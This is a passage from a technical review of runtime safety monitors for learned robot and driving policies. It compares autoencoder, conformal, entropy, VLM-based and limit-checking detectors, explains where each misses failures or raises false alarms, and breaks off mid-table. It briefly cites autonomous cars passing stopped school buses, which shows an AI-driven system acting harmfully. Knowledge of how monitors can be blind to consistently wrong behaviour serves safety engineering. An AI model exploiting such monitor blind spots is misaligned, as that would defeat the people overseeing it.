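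The middle column covers harmless novelty, meaning windows in which the car was driving through rain or dusk and did not crash soon afterwards. At ε = 0.05 the monitor flagged 405 windows that preceded a misbehaviour and 1,027 that did not, so only 28% of its alarms in the new conditions were correct.

Stocco and Calzana also report that prediction remained fairly good up to six seconds ahead. They advise caution because the tracks contained a high level of artificial bad weather throughout. The monitor may have been responding to heavy rain that began long before the car got into difficulty, which could still be useful but is different from recognising an approaching crash.

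A monitor with a good AUROC can still miss most misbehaviours if its threshold is badly placed. Another version of SelfOracle, which predicted each frame from the frames before it, had an AUROC of 0.915, almost the same as the 0.924 of the autoencoder in the table. But at ε = 0.05 it predicted only 10% of misbehaviours. It also raised almost no false alarms in normal driving, although the design allowed for 5%. The gamma curve probably fitted this version's errors poorly and put the threshold too high.

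*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) used the same simulator with a threshold of 0.05 for its own autoencoder. It reports that cars strayed from the lane and hit the roadside more often once the error passed the threshold. Checking a threshold against bad driving in this way links it to danger to some extent, but requires a place where cars can crash safely.

### When the autoencoder rebuilds too much

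SelfOracle's alarms depend on the autoencoder reconstructing unfamiliar scenes badly. Training does not ensure this, because it reduces reconstruction error only on normal scenes.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that simple autoencoders can perfectly rebuild points arbitrarily far from their training data. Their basic example translates easily to a delivery robot. Suppose the monitor reads the speeds of the left and right wheels. In the normal data the robot drives straight at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, so the two speeds are always equal. The autoencoder can store that speed once and copy it to both wheels:

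| Situation | Wheel speeds (m/s) | Rebuilt speeds (m/s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 |
| Gentle turn | 1.0 and 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Runaway robot | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 |

The runaway robot gets a perfect score, while the gentle turn may set off the alarm, because the network has learnt that the wheel speeds match but not that 10 metres per second is too fast. Bouman and Heskes prove that this failure can occur in autoencoders that only add and multiply by fixed weights, and in a simple case of the more flexible kind. They also find it in experiments with flexible networks on more complicated data.

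The same failure can occur with images. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on seven of the ten handwritten digits and then tested it on the other three. It classified 83% of the unseen digits as familiar, although it was good at flagging letters. Digits share many of the same strokes, so the network could probably reconstruct a 3 from what it had learnt about other digits. A driving monitor could make a similar mistake at a zebra crossing, where two nearly identical images may differ only in whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

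Rausch and colleagues first narrowed the code to seven numbers, one for each known digit, and reshaped the other layers. With these changes, the share of unseen digits that passed as familiar fell to 8%. They then ran a digit classifier on each original image and its rebuilt version, and flagged the image if the two labels differed. This caught every unseen digit but raised the false alarm rate on known digits from 8% to 20%.

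The experiment used only 100 test images of each kind, and the researchers had tuned the layer sizes for this task, so the perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the monitor works. They argue that false alarms matter less for safety than misses. This is true of a single decision, but a delivery robot that stopped at every fifth familiar scene would be little use.

A comparison on real robots suggests that the weakness matters in practice. On Ward and colleagues' cable-handling recordings, an autoencoder's reconstruction error caught 46% of failed runs, while their own monitor caught 95%. Their monitor uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will sense next from recent observations and actions. Its score is the model's uncertainty about that prediction. There were only nine failed runs, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is large.

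### Hidden Markov models of a routine

Azzalini (2022), in *Detecting Anomalies in the Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, used a hidden Markov model to represent robots that repeat a routine. The model treats the routine as a set of states, such as "heading north", which the sensors do not report directly. Each state has a typical range of sensor readings and a probability of leading to each of the others.

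One of the robots was a small boat that followed a set path on Lake Garda to monitor water quality. The model used the boat's heading, speed, acceleration, propeller power and position, recorded once a second. An expert approved the first day's recordings as normal. The model had three states, a number chosen using a standard criterion that weighs better fit against extra complexity. The states matched the upward, downward and rightward legs of the path on the map.

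While the boat is running, the monitor works through these steps:

1. Take the latest 50 readings.
2. Work out the most likely state for each reading, and find the state that occurs most often.
3. Fit a bell curve to the readings in that state, with one dimension for each sensor value.
4. Measure how far this curve is from the normal curve for the same state.

The measure in step 4 is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and approaches 1 as they cease to overlap. For a single sensor value, where both curves have the same spread σ and their averages are μ₁ and μ₂, the squared distance is:

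H² = 1 − exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 8σ²)

Suppose a delivery robot normally crosses a car park at 1.0 metre per second, with a spread of 0.1. An average speed of 1.1 gives a score of 0.12, 1.2 gives 0.39 and 1.4 gives 0.86. A threshold on this fixed scale is easier to interpret than one on the more common score, the likelihood of the readings under the model, which has no upper limit.

The expert judged the boat's runs to be normal on days 2 to 10 and abnormal on day 11. On day 11, the Hellinger score separated normal from abnormal moments better than the likelihood, with an AUROC about 6% higher. The likelihood also rose on day 2 along downward stretches that looked regular.

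Azzalini also compared complete runs by fitting a new model to each one and measuring its distance from the normal model. The distance was 0.011 for day 2 and 0.242 for day 11. The downward leg accounted for 87% of the day 11 distance, so a mechanic would know where to look. An autoencoder's error is less useful for this because it shows only that the whole image was hard to reconstruct.

The other test used a robot that looks for an elderly person at home and suggests activities. An expert labelled four of its 149 runs as abnormal. After learning each room's routine from a single run, the method gave all four a high distance and the rest a low one.

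This was a perfect result for anomaly detection, but only one of the four abnormal runs was a clear failure, in which the robot got stuck against furniture. Two others were abnormal only because the person was somewhere unexpected and the robot changed its path to find a suitable place to talk. In the remaining run, the robot moved faster than usual. An operator who wanted alarms only for failures would have received one useful alarm, two false alarms, and one that could be either, depending on what speed counted as too fast.

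### From flagged frames to alarms per hour

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 108 flagged frames an hour. SelfOracle's false alarm rate of 4.6% per three-second window means about 55 alarms an hour of ordinary driving. At the stricter setting, there would be two or three an hour.

The number of interruptions that 108 flagged frames would cause depends on how the frames cluster. Scores in neighbouring frames are correlated. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels only five centimetres between frames, so if glare from a shop window raises the score in one frame, it will probably raise it in the next. The 108 frames could be 108 separate alarms or a single burst lasting 3.6 seconds.

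Suppose each trip takes 20 minutes, or 36,000 frames. If every frame had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, practically every trip would contain one. If the same number of flagged frames came in one burst an hour, only about one trip in three would contain a false alarm.

Dependence between frames also makes a threshold seem to rest on more data than it does. If five trips supply 180,000 frames and the threshold is set so that 0.1% exceed it, 180 frames lie above it. All 180 might come from one shop window on one sunny afternoon. The company in effect has five examples of a trip, and fitting a smooth curve to the frames does not add more. SelfOracle fits its gamma curve as if the errors were independent, although its measured false alarm rate in normal driving came close to the intended 5%.

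### The conformal threshold

A common remedy is to keep one score for each run. Ward and colleagues smooth the scores within a run and take the maximum. Frames within the run may then depend on one another as much as they like, provided that the runs themselves are comparable. Conformal prediction turns these maxima into a threshold with a known false alarm rate. Huang and colleagues use an especially simple version:

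1. Collect N successful runs that played no part in training the model.
2. Record the highest score that each run reaches, which is its peak.
3. Sort the peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α, and use as the threshold the peak at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounding up.

With 19 runs and α = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If the robot makes another successful run that resembles the earlier ones, the new run's peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The run raises a false alarm only if its peak is the highest, which has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%.

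The argument depends only on the order of the peaks, so they don't have to follow any particular distribution. Setting the threshold this way would have avoided the problem with SelfOracle's frame-predicting version, whose threshold was apparently too high because its errors did not follow a gamma distribution.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected. If their 19 runs happen to be unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low. The true false alarm rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 peaks fall within the lowest 90% of peaks from normal runs, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

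Small samples also limit how low α can go. With N runs, the lowest α this method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so guaranteeing 5% requires at least 19 runs and guaranteeing 1% requires at least 99. Ward and colleagues had seven runs for each threshold, so the lowest α they could guarantee was 12.5%, and they aimed for 15%. Their monitor classified 88% of normal runs as normal on average, but the figure varied widely with how they divided the recordings.

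Some researchers set the threshold without the "+1" in step 4. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the plain 90% quantile of the peaks. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also omits the correction and therefore describes its error level as approximate. The difference is negligible with hundreds of runs, but with 19 runs the plain 95% quantile usually lies just above the second-highest peak, so the false alarm rate is closer to 10% than to 5%.

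The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave successful and failed runs nearly the same score could satisfy it and still miss almost every failure. As *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out, a guarantee about detecting failures would need failed runs as well as successful ones. Without such a guarantee, researchers can only measure detection by testing. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the wrist-camera monitor caught 93.4% of failures with a false alarm rate of 4.7%, averaged over four trainings. The researchers had deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by making the gripper open or freezing the camera image, and natural failures may be harder to detect.

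The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new run and the earlier ones could have come in any order without changing the probabilities. New behaviour violates this assumption. Suppose a company sets the threshold from trips along the usual pavement, and then the robot learns to use alleys. The alley trips come from a different source, so the ranking argument doesn't apply to them. The false alarm rate is still 5% on pavement trips, but if the robot uses alleys on 10% of its safe trips and the monitor flags 80% of those, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%.

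Wear can have the same effect. Ward and colleagues list ageing hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators work among the reasons the guarantee may not strictly hold in use, so some later methods adjust the threshold after deployment.

### FAIL-Detect and a threshold that changes during the task

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. It uses only successful runs, and its alarm threshold changes during a task.

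Xu and colleagues get their most consistent score from a density model. They train a network to map observations from successful runs to random noise, whose values cluster around zero. A familiar observation should land near the centre, while an unfamiliar one may land far away, so the score is the squared distance from the centre. The full density of the original observation would also include the stretching term from the change-of-variables formula, but they leave it out of this score because it is hard to estimate with hundreds or thousands of measurements. They also tested a version that includes it, along with several other scores.

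A constant threshold works poorly for a robot arm because normal scores are higher at some moments than at others. Suppose the score averages 5 during a normal grasp and 1 while the arm carries the object. A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal scores during the grasp, so it might be 8. If the object slips while the arm is carrying it and the score jumps from 1 to 4, the monitor does not raise an alarm.

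FAIL-Detect sets a threshold for each moment t:

η(t) = μ(t) + h · s(t)

The engineers divide the successful runs into two groups. From the first group, they calculate the average score μ(t) and a scale s(t), which can be larger where normal runs vary more. For each run in the second group, they find the furthest its score rises above μ(t), measured in units of s(t). They then choose h so that about 95% of these maxima lie below it. If s is 2 during the grasp and 0.5 during the carry, an h of 1.5 gives thresholds of 8 and 1.75, and the slip that scores 4 now raises an alarm. Because each run still contributes a single maximum, the intended 5% false alarm rate applies to the whole run.

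The tests covered four simulated tasks: putting a square nut on a rod, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer from one arm to another and assembling a frame. On real robots, two arms either folded a towel or stood up a fallen cup and wiped up the spill. To change the conditions in simulation, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through a run. On the real robots, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or supplied a green towel when training had included only white and grey ones.

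They compared their scores with STAC and with a clustering method that measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 typical ones. The noise-based score was among the best three for accuracy in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation, and STAC was in nine. STAC samples 256 plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, against about 0.04 for the noise-based score. It also usually detected a failure only after a successful run would have ended.

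Part of STAC's delay came from its constant threshold. On the nut task in familiar conditions, successful runs took 151 time steps on average. STAC took 352 steps to detect a failure with the constant threshold and 119 with a time-varying one. The time-varying threshold did not always improve accuracy, which fell on the can task in both familiar and changed conditions.

FAIL-Detect's accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Each figure is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, using whichever score did best in each setting. An engineer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. If a monitor kept false alarms at the intended 5%, an accuracy of 76% would mean it caught only 57% of failures.

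On real robots, Xu and colleagues also set the threshold h from only 12 to 23 successful runs. Twelve runs are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 13, or 7.7%. In simulation, they had more than 500 runs per task for one kind of policy.

Thresholds set under familiar conditions worked well in simulation, even after the camera moved. On the real robots, they often failed when the starting conditions were new. The policy still succeeded in 58% of 50 runs with the crumpled towel, and in 52% or 76% with the green towel, depending on the type of policy. But most of the scoring methods performed worse, and in some cases the monitor flagged nearly every successful run.

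Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. This is reasonable if a jerky arm could hurt somebody or damage something, but if the robot only has to fold the towel, the alarms were false. The researchers also tried setting the threshold from successful runs in the new conditions. This requires somebody to crumple the towel, let the robot try and record which attempts succeed before the monitor is useful there.

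## Adding evidence that separates harmless novelty from danger

In some tests, FAIL-Detect flagged nearly every successful run with the crumpled towel, because its score measured only how far a scene differed from earlier ones. To avoid flagging those runs and still catch the failures, a monitor needs information that normal data do not contain. Researchers have looked for it in the policy's plans, runs people labelled as failures, task progress and written safety limits.

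Adding this evidence can help a monitor once the robot has rounded the bend in the alley and the steps or parked cars are in view, but it can't reveal them beforehand.

### Disagreement among the policy's plans

Many robot policies are partly random, so they can produce several different plans from the same camera image. FIPER samples a batch of plans and measures how much they differ. It raises an alarm only if the plans differ widely and the scene is unfamiliar.

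FIPER measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation:

1. Take a neural network with random weights and freeze it. For any input, it returns an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers.
2. Train a second network to reproduce those numbers on observations from successful runs.
3. While the robot works, feed each new observation to both networks and measure the distance between their outputs.

The second network learnt to match the first only on familiar observations, so the distance tends to grow on unfamiliar ones. Both networks receive the policy's internal features instead of raw images. A change that barely affects those features, such as new paint on a wall, should therefore barely affect the score.

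The measure of disagreement is action-chunk entropy, an action chunk being a short sequence of planned movements. For each step of the chunk, FIPER sorts the sampled positions into bins and computes their entropy:

E = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of plans in bin i. FIPER then adds up the entropies of all the steps.

Entropy works better than variance because a competent policy may have two good plans. Suppose a robot arm has to reach past a box, and four of eight sampled plans pass 30 centimetres to the left of the box's centre while the other four pass 30 centimetres to the right. The standard deviation is 30 centimetres, but the plans fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the eight plans instead cross at 8-centimetre intervals, from 28 centimetres on the left to 28 on the right, some of them hit the box. The standard deviation falls to 18 centimetres, but the entropy rises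 to 3 bits.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd frame rarely causes an alarm. Because an alarm requires both scores to exceed their thresholds, the false alarm rate can't be higher than it would be with either score alone.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports tests on three simulated tasks and two real ones. The researchers changed the size of the blocks, the position of the targets or the starting position of the rope or chair, so some runs succeeded in unfamiliar conditions. They fitted the monitor to 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Accuracy in this table again averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed:

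| Task | Unfamiliarity alone | Disagreement alone | Both (FIPER) | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 59% | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 70% | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 55% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 72% | 82% | 85% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 80% | 80% | 96% | 92% |
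| Average | 67% | 74% | 78% | 69% for the best single method |

The combination helped most on the real robots. In simulation it added almost nothing to the disagreement score, and on each task some earlier method did at least as well, though none did well on all five. On average, FIPER's correct alarms came 30% of the way through the time allowed for the task.

The 78% average includes a high false alarm rate. FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. With a conformal threshold, it caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs. With an alarm raised whenever either score passed its conformal threshold, it caught 98% of failures but flagged 82% of successful runs. The researchers chose the window length and threshold type using results from these same five tasks, so FIPER would probably do somewhat worse on a new task.

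### A policy that is consistently wrong

Under FIPER's rule, either score can block the alarm, so if the sampled plans agree, there is no alarm however strange the scene is. This is right when the delivery robot has learnt to use alleys and all its plans lead safely down the middle of one. But there is also no alarm when the robot mistakes a loading ramp for a pavement and all its plans lead up the ramp, because the plans can agree even when the policy has settled on the wrong response.

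Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, measured how often STAC, their check on successive plans, misses this kind of failure. In two simulated tasks, closing a box and covering an object, they created conditions in which the policy mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing. STAC detected only 44% of those failures. FIPER checks for disagreement within one batch of plans instead of between successive plans, but it would probably miss many of the same failures.

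FIPER might do worse on a case like Waymo's school-bus violations. The behaviour had become familiar, so both of FIPER's scores would have been low if the software consistently chose to pull away.

Disagreement may also be a weaker signal in VLA models. *SAFE* (2025) compares many failure detectors on three of these models in simulation. Detectors based on the probabilities a model assigned to its possible actions had average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62, so some did no better than guessing. Measuring the spread of ten sampled actions worked better, with an AUROC of 0.71.

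### Learning from labelled failures

*SAFE* proposes a detector that learns from both failed and successful runs. The failed runs provide an estimate of u(x), the frequency of an observation x in unsafe episodes, which was the missing term in Bayes' rule.

The researchers first plotted a VLA model's internal features during ten simulated tasks. Features from failed runs gathered in one region of the plot, even when the tasks involved different objects and instructions. In one run, the robot dropped a pot halfway through, and the features moved into that region. If failures on different tasks produce similar features, a detector might recognise failures on a task it has no recordings of.

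At each step t, a small network turns the features eₜ into a number g(eₜ) between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

sₜ = g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … + g(eₜ)

Training raises this total in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. People only have to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when a failed run went wrong. A second version of the detector replaces the running total with a network that keeps a memory from one step to the next.

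The researchers held back some tasks from training and tested the detectors on both groups. These are the average AUROCs in simulation:

| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE with a running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE with a memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to the nearest successful and failed examples | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| FAIL-Detect's noise-based score, extended to use failures | 0.80 | 0.71 |

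All four methods do about equally well on familiar tasks and differ only on new ones. The methods in the last two rows also use labelled failures, so labels alone don't explain SAFE's advantage. The researchers attribute it to the learned network, which can pick out the features that matter for failure on any task, whereas a plain distance treats all features alike.

A running total tends to be higher in longer runs, and failed runs often last until the time limit, so the first version's result may partly reflect run length. The version with a memory did about as well, which suggests that run length doesn't fully explain the result.

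### Whether the warning comes in time, and whether its error rates hold

A detector can have a high AUROC even if it reacts only after a failure has happened, such as when a dropped cup has already hit the floor. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore built a detector, VLA-TuG, to raise the alarm before a failure begins. They used Google's Gemini model to label videos of 3,180 runs with the type of each failure, such as a missed grasp, and the moment it became apparent. They then trained VLA-TuG on the part of each failed run before that moment. They reasoned that later footage teaches a detector what a failed run looks like instead of what leads up to one.

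Their main measure is the share of failures caught by the time they begin, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20%. VLA-TuG and the memory version of SAFE compare as follows:

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks (simulated) | 68% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
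| New combinations of skill, object and place (simulated) | 67% | 47% | 65% | 41% |
| A wholly new skill (simulated) | 68% | 39% | 63% | 30% |
| New tasks (real robot) | 48% | 26% | 45% | 25% |

In simulation, VLA-TuG's lead over the other detector is largest when the skill is new, which is when an adaptable robot most needs a monitor. But its score still falls by more than 40% in that case. On new tasks with the real robot, both detectors are only slightly better than guessing.

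Operators also want to know a detector's error rates before relying on it. Conformal thresholds set from successful runs alone bound only false alarms, but Podolinsky and colleagues can also bound missed failures by using labelled failures. Their statistical method, Learn then Test, checks candidate thresholds against held-out successes and failures. It accepts a threshold only if the data give 90% joint confidence that the false alarm rate is below one target and the share of failures caught in time is above another. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

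The researchers ran 14 trials in simulation, holding back different tasks or skills. The method found no acceptable threshold in four to seven of the trials, depending on the targets. In the rest, both bounds always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the bound on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of those remaining trials, compared with at most 21% for conformal thresholds. The bound on failures caught in time held in 57% to 90% of them.

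The 86% is only six trials out of seven, and the 21% is three out of 14. The second total is larger because the conformal methods always return a threshold, so they kept the difficult trials that Learn then Test had dropped. Still, a method that reports in advance that it can't meet a target is more useful than one that misses the target without warning.

The two bounds also give a minimum for the share of alarms that are real. In these trials that minimum was between 58% and 71%, but it would be much lower for a robot that rarely fails.

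Labels limit what such a detector can learn. Both studies define failure as not completing the task, so a robot that knocks over somebody's glass while putting away the plates may count as a success. The labels also leave out harms that are too rare or too dangerous to appear in the labelled runs. People can add labels as the robots work, but each new kind of harm then has to happen at least once before the detector can learn from it.

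### Consistency and progress over time

Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues built around STAC, needs no failed runs. Its extra information is a written description of the task.

STAC detects erratic behaviour by adding up the differences between successive plans over the whole run and raising an alarm when the total is higher than in most successful runs. To detect failures in which the robot steadily does the wrong thing, Sentinel uses a vision-language model (VLM), which can answer questions about images. The VLM receives the video so far, the task description, the time elapsed and the time allowed, and classifies the run as "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the VLM detects a failure.

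One simulated test shows how much this can help with harmless novelty. Two mobile robots had to close a box, and the researchers changed its size and proportions. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from familiar image features | 100% | 100% |
| STAC | 99% | 7% |
| VLM | 69% | 5% |
| Sentinel (STAC and VLM) | 100% | 10% |

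The monitor in the first row flagged every run because every box was unfamiliar. STAC passed nearly all the successful runs because it compares the policy's plans with one another, and those plans stayed consistent when the robots could handle the new box. The VLM can accept a new way of closing a box as long as the lid is going down.

The VLM needed the video to do this. Given only a single image, it flagged every run, presumably because a half-closed box looks much the same whether the lid is moving or stuck. On the tasks where STAC alone caught 44% of failures, adding the VLM raised that to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by 7%.

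Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel caught more than 97% of failures overall. The tests covered one type of policy and a handful of tasks, and the researchers changed only the size, shape or position of objects. In the real-robot test, which consisted of 20 attempts to push a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of the ten successes. That result is encouraging, but a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would still catch ten out of ten about one time in 20.

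The 97% figure includes alarms raised at any point in a failed run, even very late. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* acknowledges that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them. It also notes that erratic behaviour and lack of progress may not cover every kind of failure. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in most of the VLM tests, took an average of 14 seconds to answer. Newer models would probably be faster and more accurate, but even a one-second delay is long enough for a robot arm to do a lot of damage.

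STAC's running total also has the same problem with run length as SAFE's. Agia and colleagues reported an accuracy above 90% for STAC on the T-shaped block. FIPER's developers got 71% when they tested STAC on the same data, probably because they used a short window of recent steps instead of a total. They found that a total identifies failed runs mainly because those runs last longer, which improves accuracy but delays the alarm.

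STAC's results also vary with the policy. In *SAFE*'s tests, a version of STAC that sampled 10 plans instead of 256 had an AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks with one VLA model and 0.48 with another.

Progress is an imperfect guide to safety. A new method that is careful but slow may look like a failure. A robot can also make good progress while causing damage, such as by closing the box on time but pushing a vase off the table. Whether the alarm sounds in that case depends on whether the VLM's instructions mention anything besides the box.

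### Predicting the breach of a stated limit

If engineers can write down what must not happen, a monitor can check for it directly. A simple example from driving is time-to-collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and gaining on it by 5 metres a second has a time-to-collision of four seconds. The monitor raises an alarm when this time falls below a limit.

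Time-to-collision misses some obvious dangers. A car 5 metres behind a lorry at the same speed isn't closing the gap, so the time is infinite, although the car will hit the lorry if the lorry brakes hard. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, covers this case with a minimum following distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the vehicle in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. If both travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a, b and B at 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 26 metres, so a car 5 metres behind is far too close.

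Neither calculation uses data on past driving, so a car taking a route or making a manoeuvre for the first time gets the same result as one that has done it a thousand times, if the distances and speeds are the same.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, point out that such rules suit particular kinds of conflict and use only a few quantities. They can miss danger that builds up from the movements of several road users, or from errors that pass between parts of the car's software. The researchers kept "no collision" as the safety limit, but trained a monitor on the messages between those parts to learn what tends to precede a collision and estimate whether one is coming. In simulation, with a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, it caught 30 to 38 percentage points more dangerous frames than the best rival. Its median warning time was between 2.8 and 4.2 seconds.

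*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between unfamiliarity and danger with a standard control problem. A small neural network moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The researchers changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, and simulated each setting 100 times. In many settings, the movements became very unlikely given the training data, but the pole and cart stayed well within their limits.

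Their monitor predicts where the system will be over the next few steps and calculates the smallest remaining margin. For a car that must stay at least c metres from every obstacle, the margin is:

r = (smallest predicted distance to any obstacle) − c

A negative r means the monitor predicts a breach. Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm whenever r is smaller than an allowance C, which it bases on its recent errors. Suppose the limit is 0.3 metres and the predicted distance is 0.5 metres, so r is 0.2. If C is 0.25, the monitor raises an alarm even though the predicted path does not breach the limit.

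The allowance changes while the car drives. C is the error that a share 1 − δₜ of recent errors do not exceed, and the monitor adjusts δₜ after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With the researchers' settings, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error beyond the allowance lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to increase C. Each error within the allowance raises δₜ by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one error in ten exceeds the allowance.

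Unlike the guarantee of an ordinary conformal threshold, this method's guarantee holds even when new conditions don't resemble old ones. But it covers only the average over a long period, so the errors that exceed the allowance could all fall in the same sharp bend. Over 200 steps, the bound guarantees that the allowance is large enough at least 79.5% of the time, and it takes about 2,000 steps for that figure to reach 89%.

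Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation on a small car in a corridor and a race car in traffic. They compared it with a version that makes the same kind of prediction but has no allowance:

| Conditions | Breaches caught, no allowance | Breaches caught, full monitor | Alarms correct, no allowance | Alarms correct, full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 of 21 laser beams missing | 48% | 94% | 100% | 76% |
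| Small car, noisy laser readings | 79% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Race car, up to five other cars | 82% | 98% | 71% | 59% |

The full monitor catches nearly every breach but raises more false alarms, and in the heaviest traffic two alarms in five are false. The allowance accounts for only part of the improvement, because the researchers also retrained the predictor on runs where its errors were large. With five laser beams missing, the allowance alone caught only 56% of breaches.

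These monitors can therefore still be sensitive to novelty through the predictor. A new manoeuvre doesn't trigger an alarm just because it is new, but the predictor makes larger errors if it has never learnt how the manoeuvre ends. The allowance for those errors then grows and causes false alarms, or the monitor misses a breach before the allowance has grown enough.

Lin and colleagues also made the tests easier for the monitor by assuming it has exact information about the map, the obstacles and the car's position. The missing laser beams affected the car's steering but not the monitor, whereas on a real car both might depend on the same broken sensor.

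### Estimating risk from noisy sensors

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of exact knowledge. In one of its simulated examples, an aircraft comes in to land while vehicles move near the runway. Its cameras give only rough positions for the vehicles, and the monitor must estimate the chance that one will be too close within a set number of steps.

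They use a hidden Markov model, as Azzalini did for the boat on Lake Garda, but their monitor's score is a probability of harm rather than a distance from normal behaviour. The hidden states are the true positions of the aircraft and the vehicles, and some of those states break the limit. From the sequence of camera readings, the monitor calculates how likely each state is and adds up the chances of reaching one that breaks the limit.

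The probabilities of moving between states come from simulated runs, and some states rarely appear in them. Suppose a van waits at a corner in only three runs and never crosses. An ordinary model would estimate its chance of crossing as zero. Skurka and colleagues instead give each probability a range, perhaps 0 to 0.5 here, which narrows as more data come in. The monitor uses the values within these ranges that give the highest risk. If a crossing would break the limit 80% of the time, the risk is 0.4, compared with zero under the ordinary model.

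The researchers compared both kinds of model with an ideal monitor that had the true probabilities. In a typical test, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half the sequences, while the model with ranges almost always overestimated it. Overestimates cause false alarms, but on the smaller problems the model with ranges did not raise many more than the ideal monitor would.

When the researchers withheld some of the variables that describe the state in a test based on the board game snakes and ladders, the model with ranges underestimated many risks. The method also worked poorly on large models, even ones with far fewer states than a city street. On an airport model with 10,760 states, its estimates were far from the ideal, and learning a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

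Robots that adapt pose a further difficulty, because engineers have to list the states and the possible moves between them before learning starts. The model can tolerate a new sequence of known moves, but it gives any unlisted move zero probability.

### Harms that nobody has written down

A stated limit allows new behaviour because it specifies an outcome and leaves the method open, but it does not cover harm outside that outcome. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so a monitor that checked only for collisions could have classed all of those manoeuvres as safe. A limit against moving off while the bus's stop arm is out would have caught them, if the sensors had detected the arm. Traffic law already contained that rule, but someone still had to add it to the monitor.

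Other harms aren't in any rulebook until they happen. A delivery robot might block the only dropped kerb that a wheelchair user can reach while it waits, without hitting anything or delaying its delivery. Once somebody complains, the company can add a limit on where its robots wait. The list of rules grows with experience, but nobody can tell how many harms it still leaves out.

### One new grasp, judged four ways

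Suppose a café robot has always picked up mugs by the handle. One morning it picks one up by the rim, with one finger inside and one outside. Its normal data contain no such grasp, so a monitor that measures only difference raises an alarm. Engineers have set limits on grip force, on tilt (20 degrees) and on distance from people. The other evidence depends on the mug:

| Evidence | Empty mug on its way to the sink | Wet mug that starts to slip | Mug of tea for a customer |
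|---|---|---|---|
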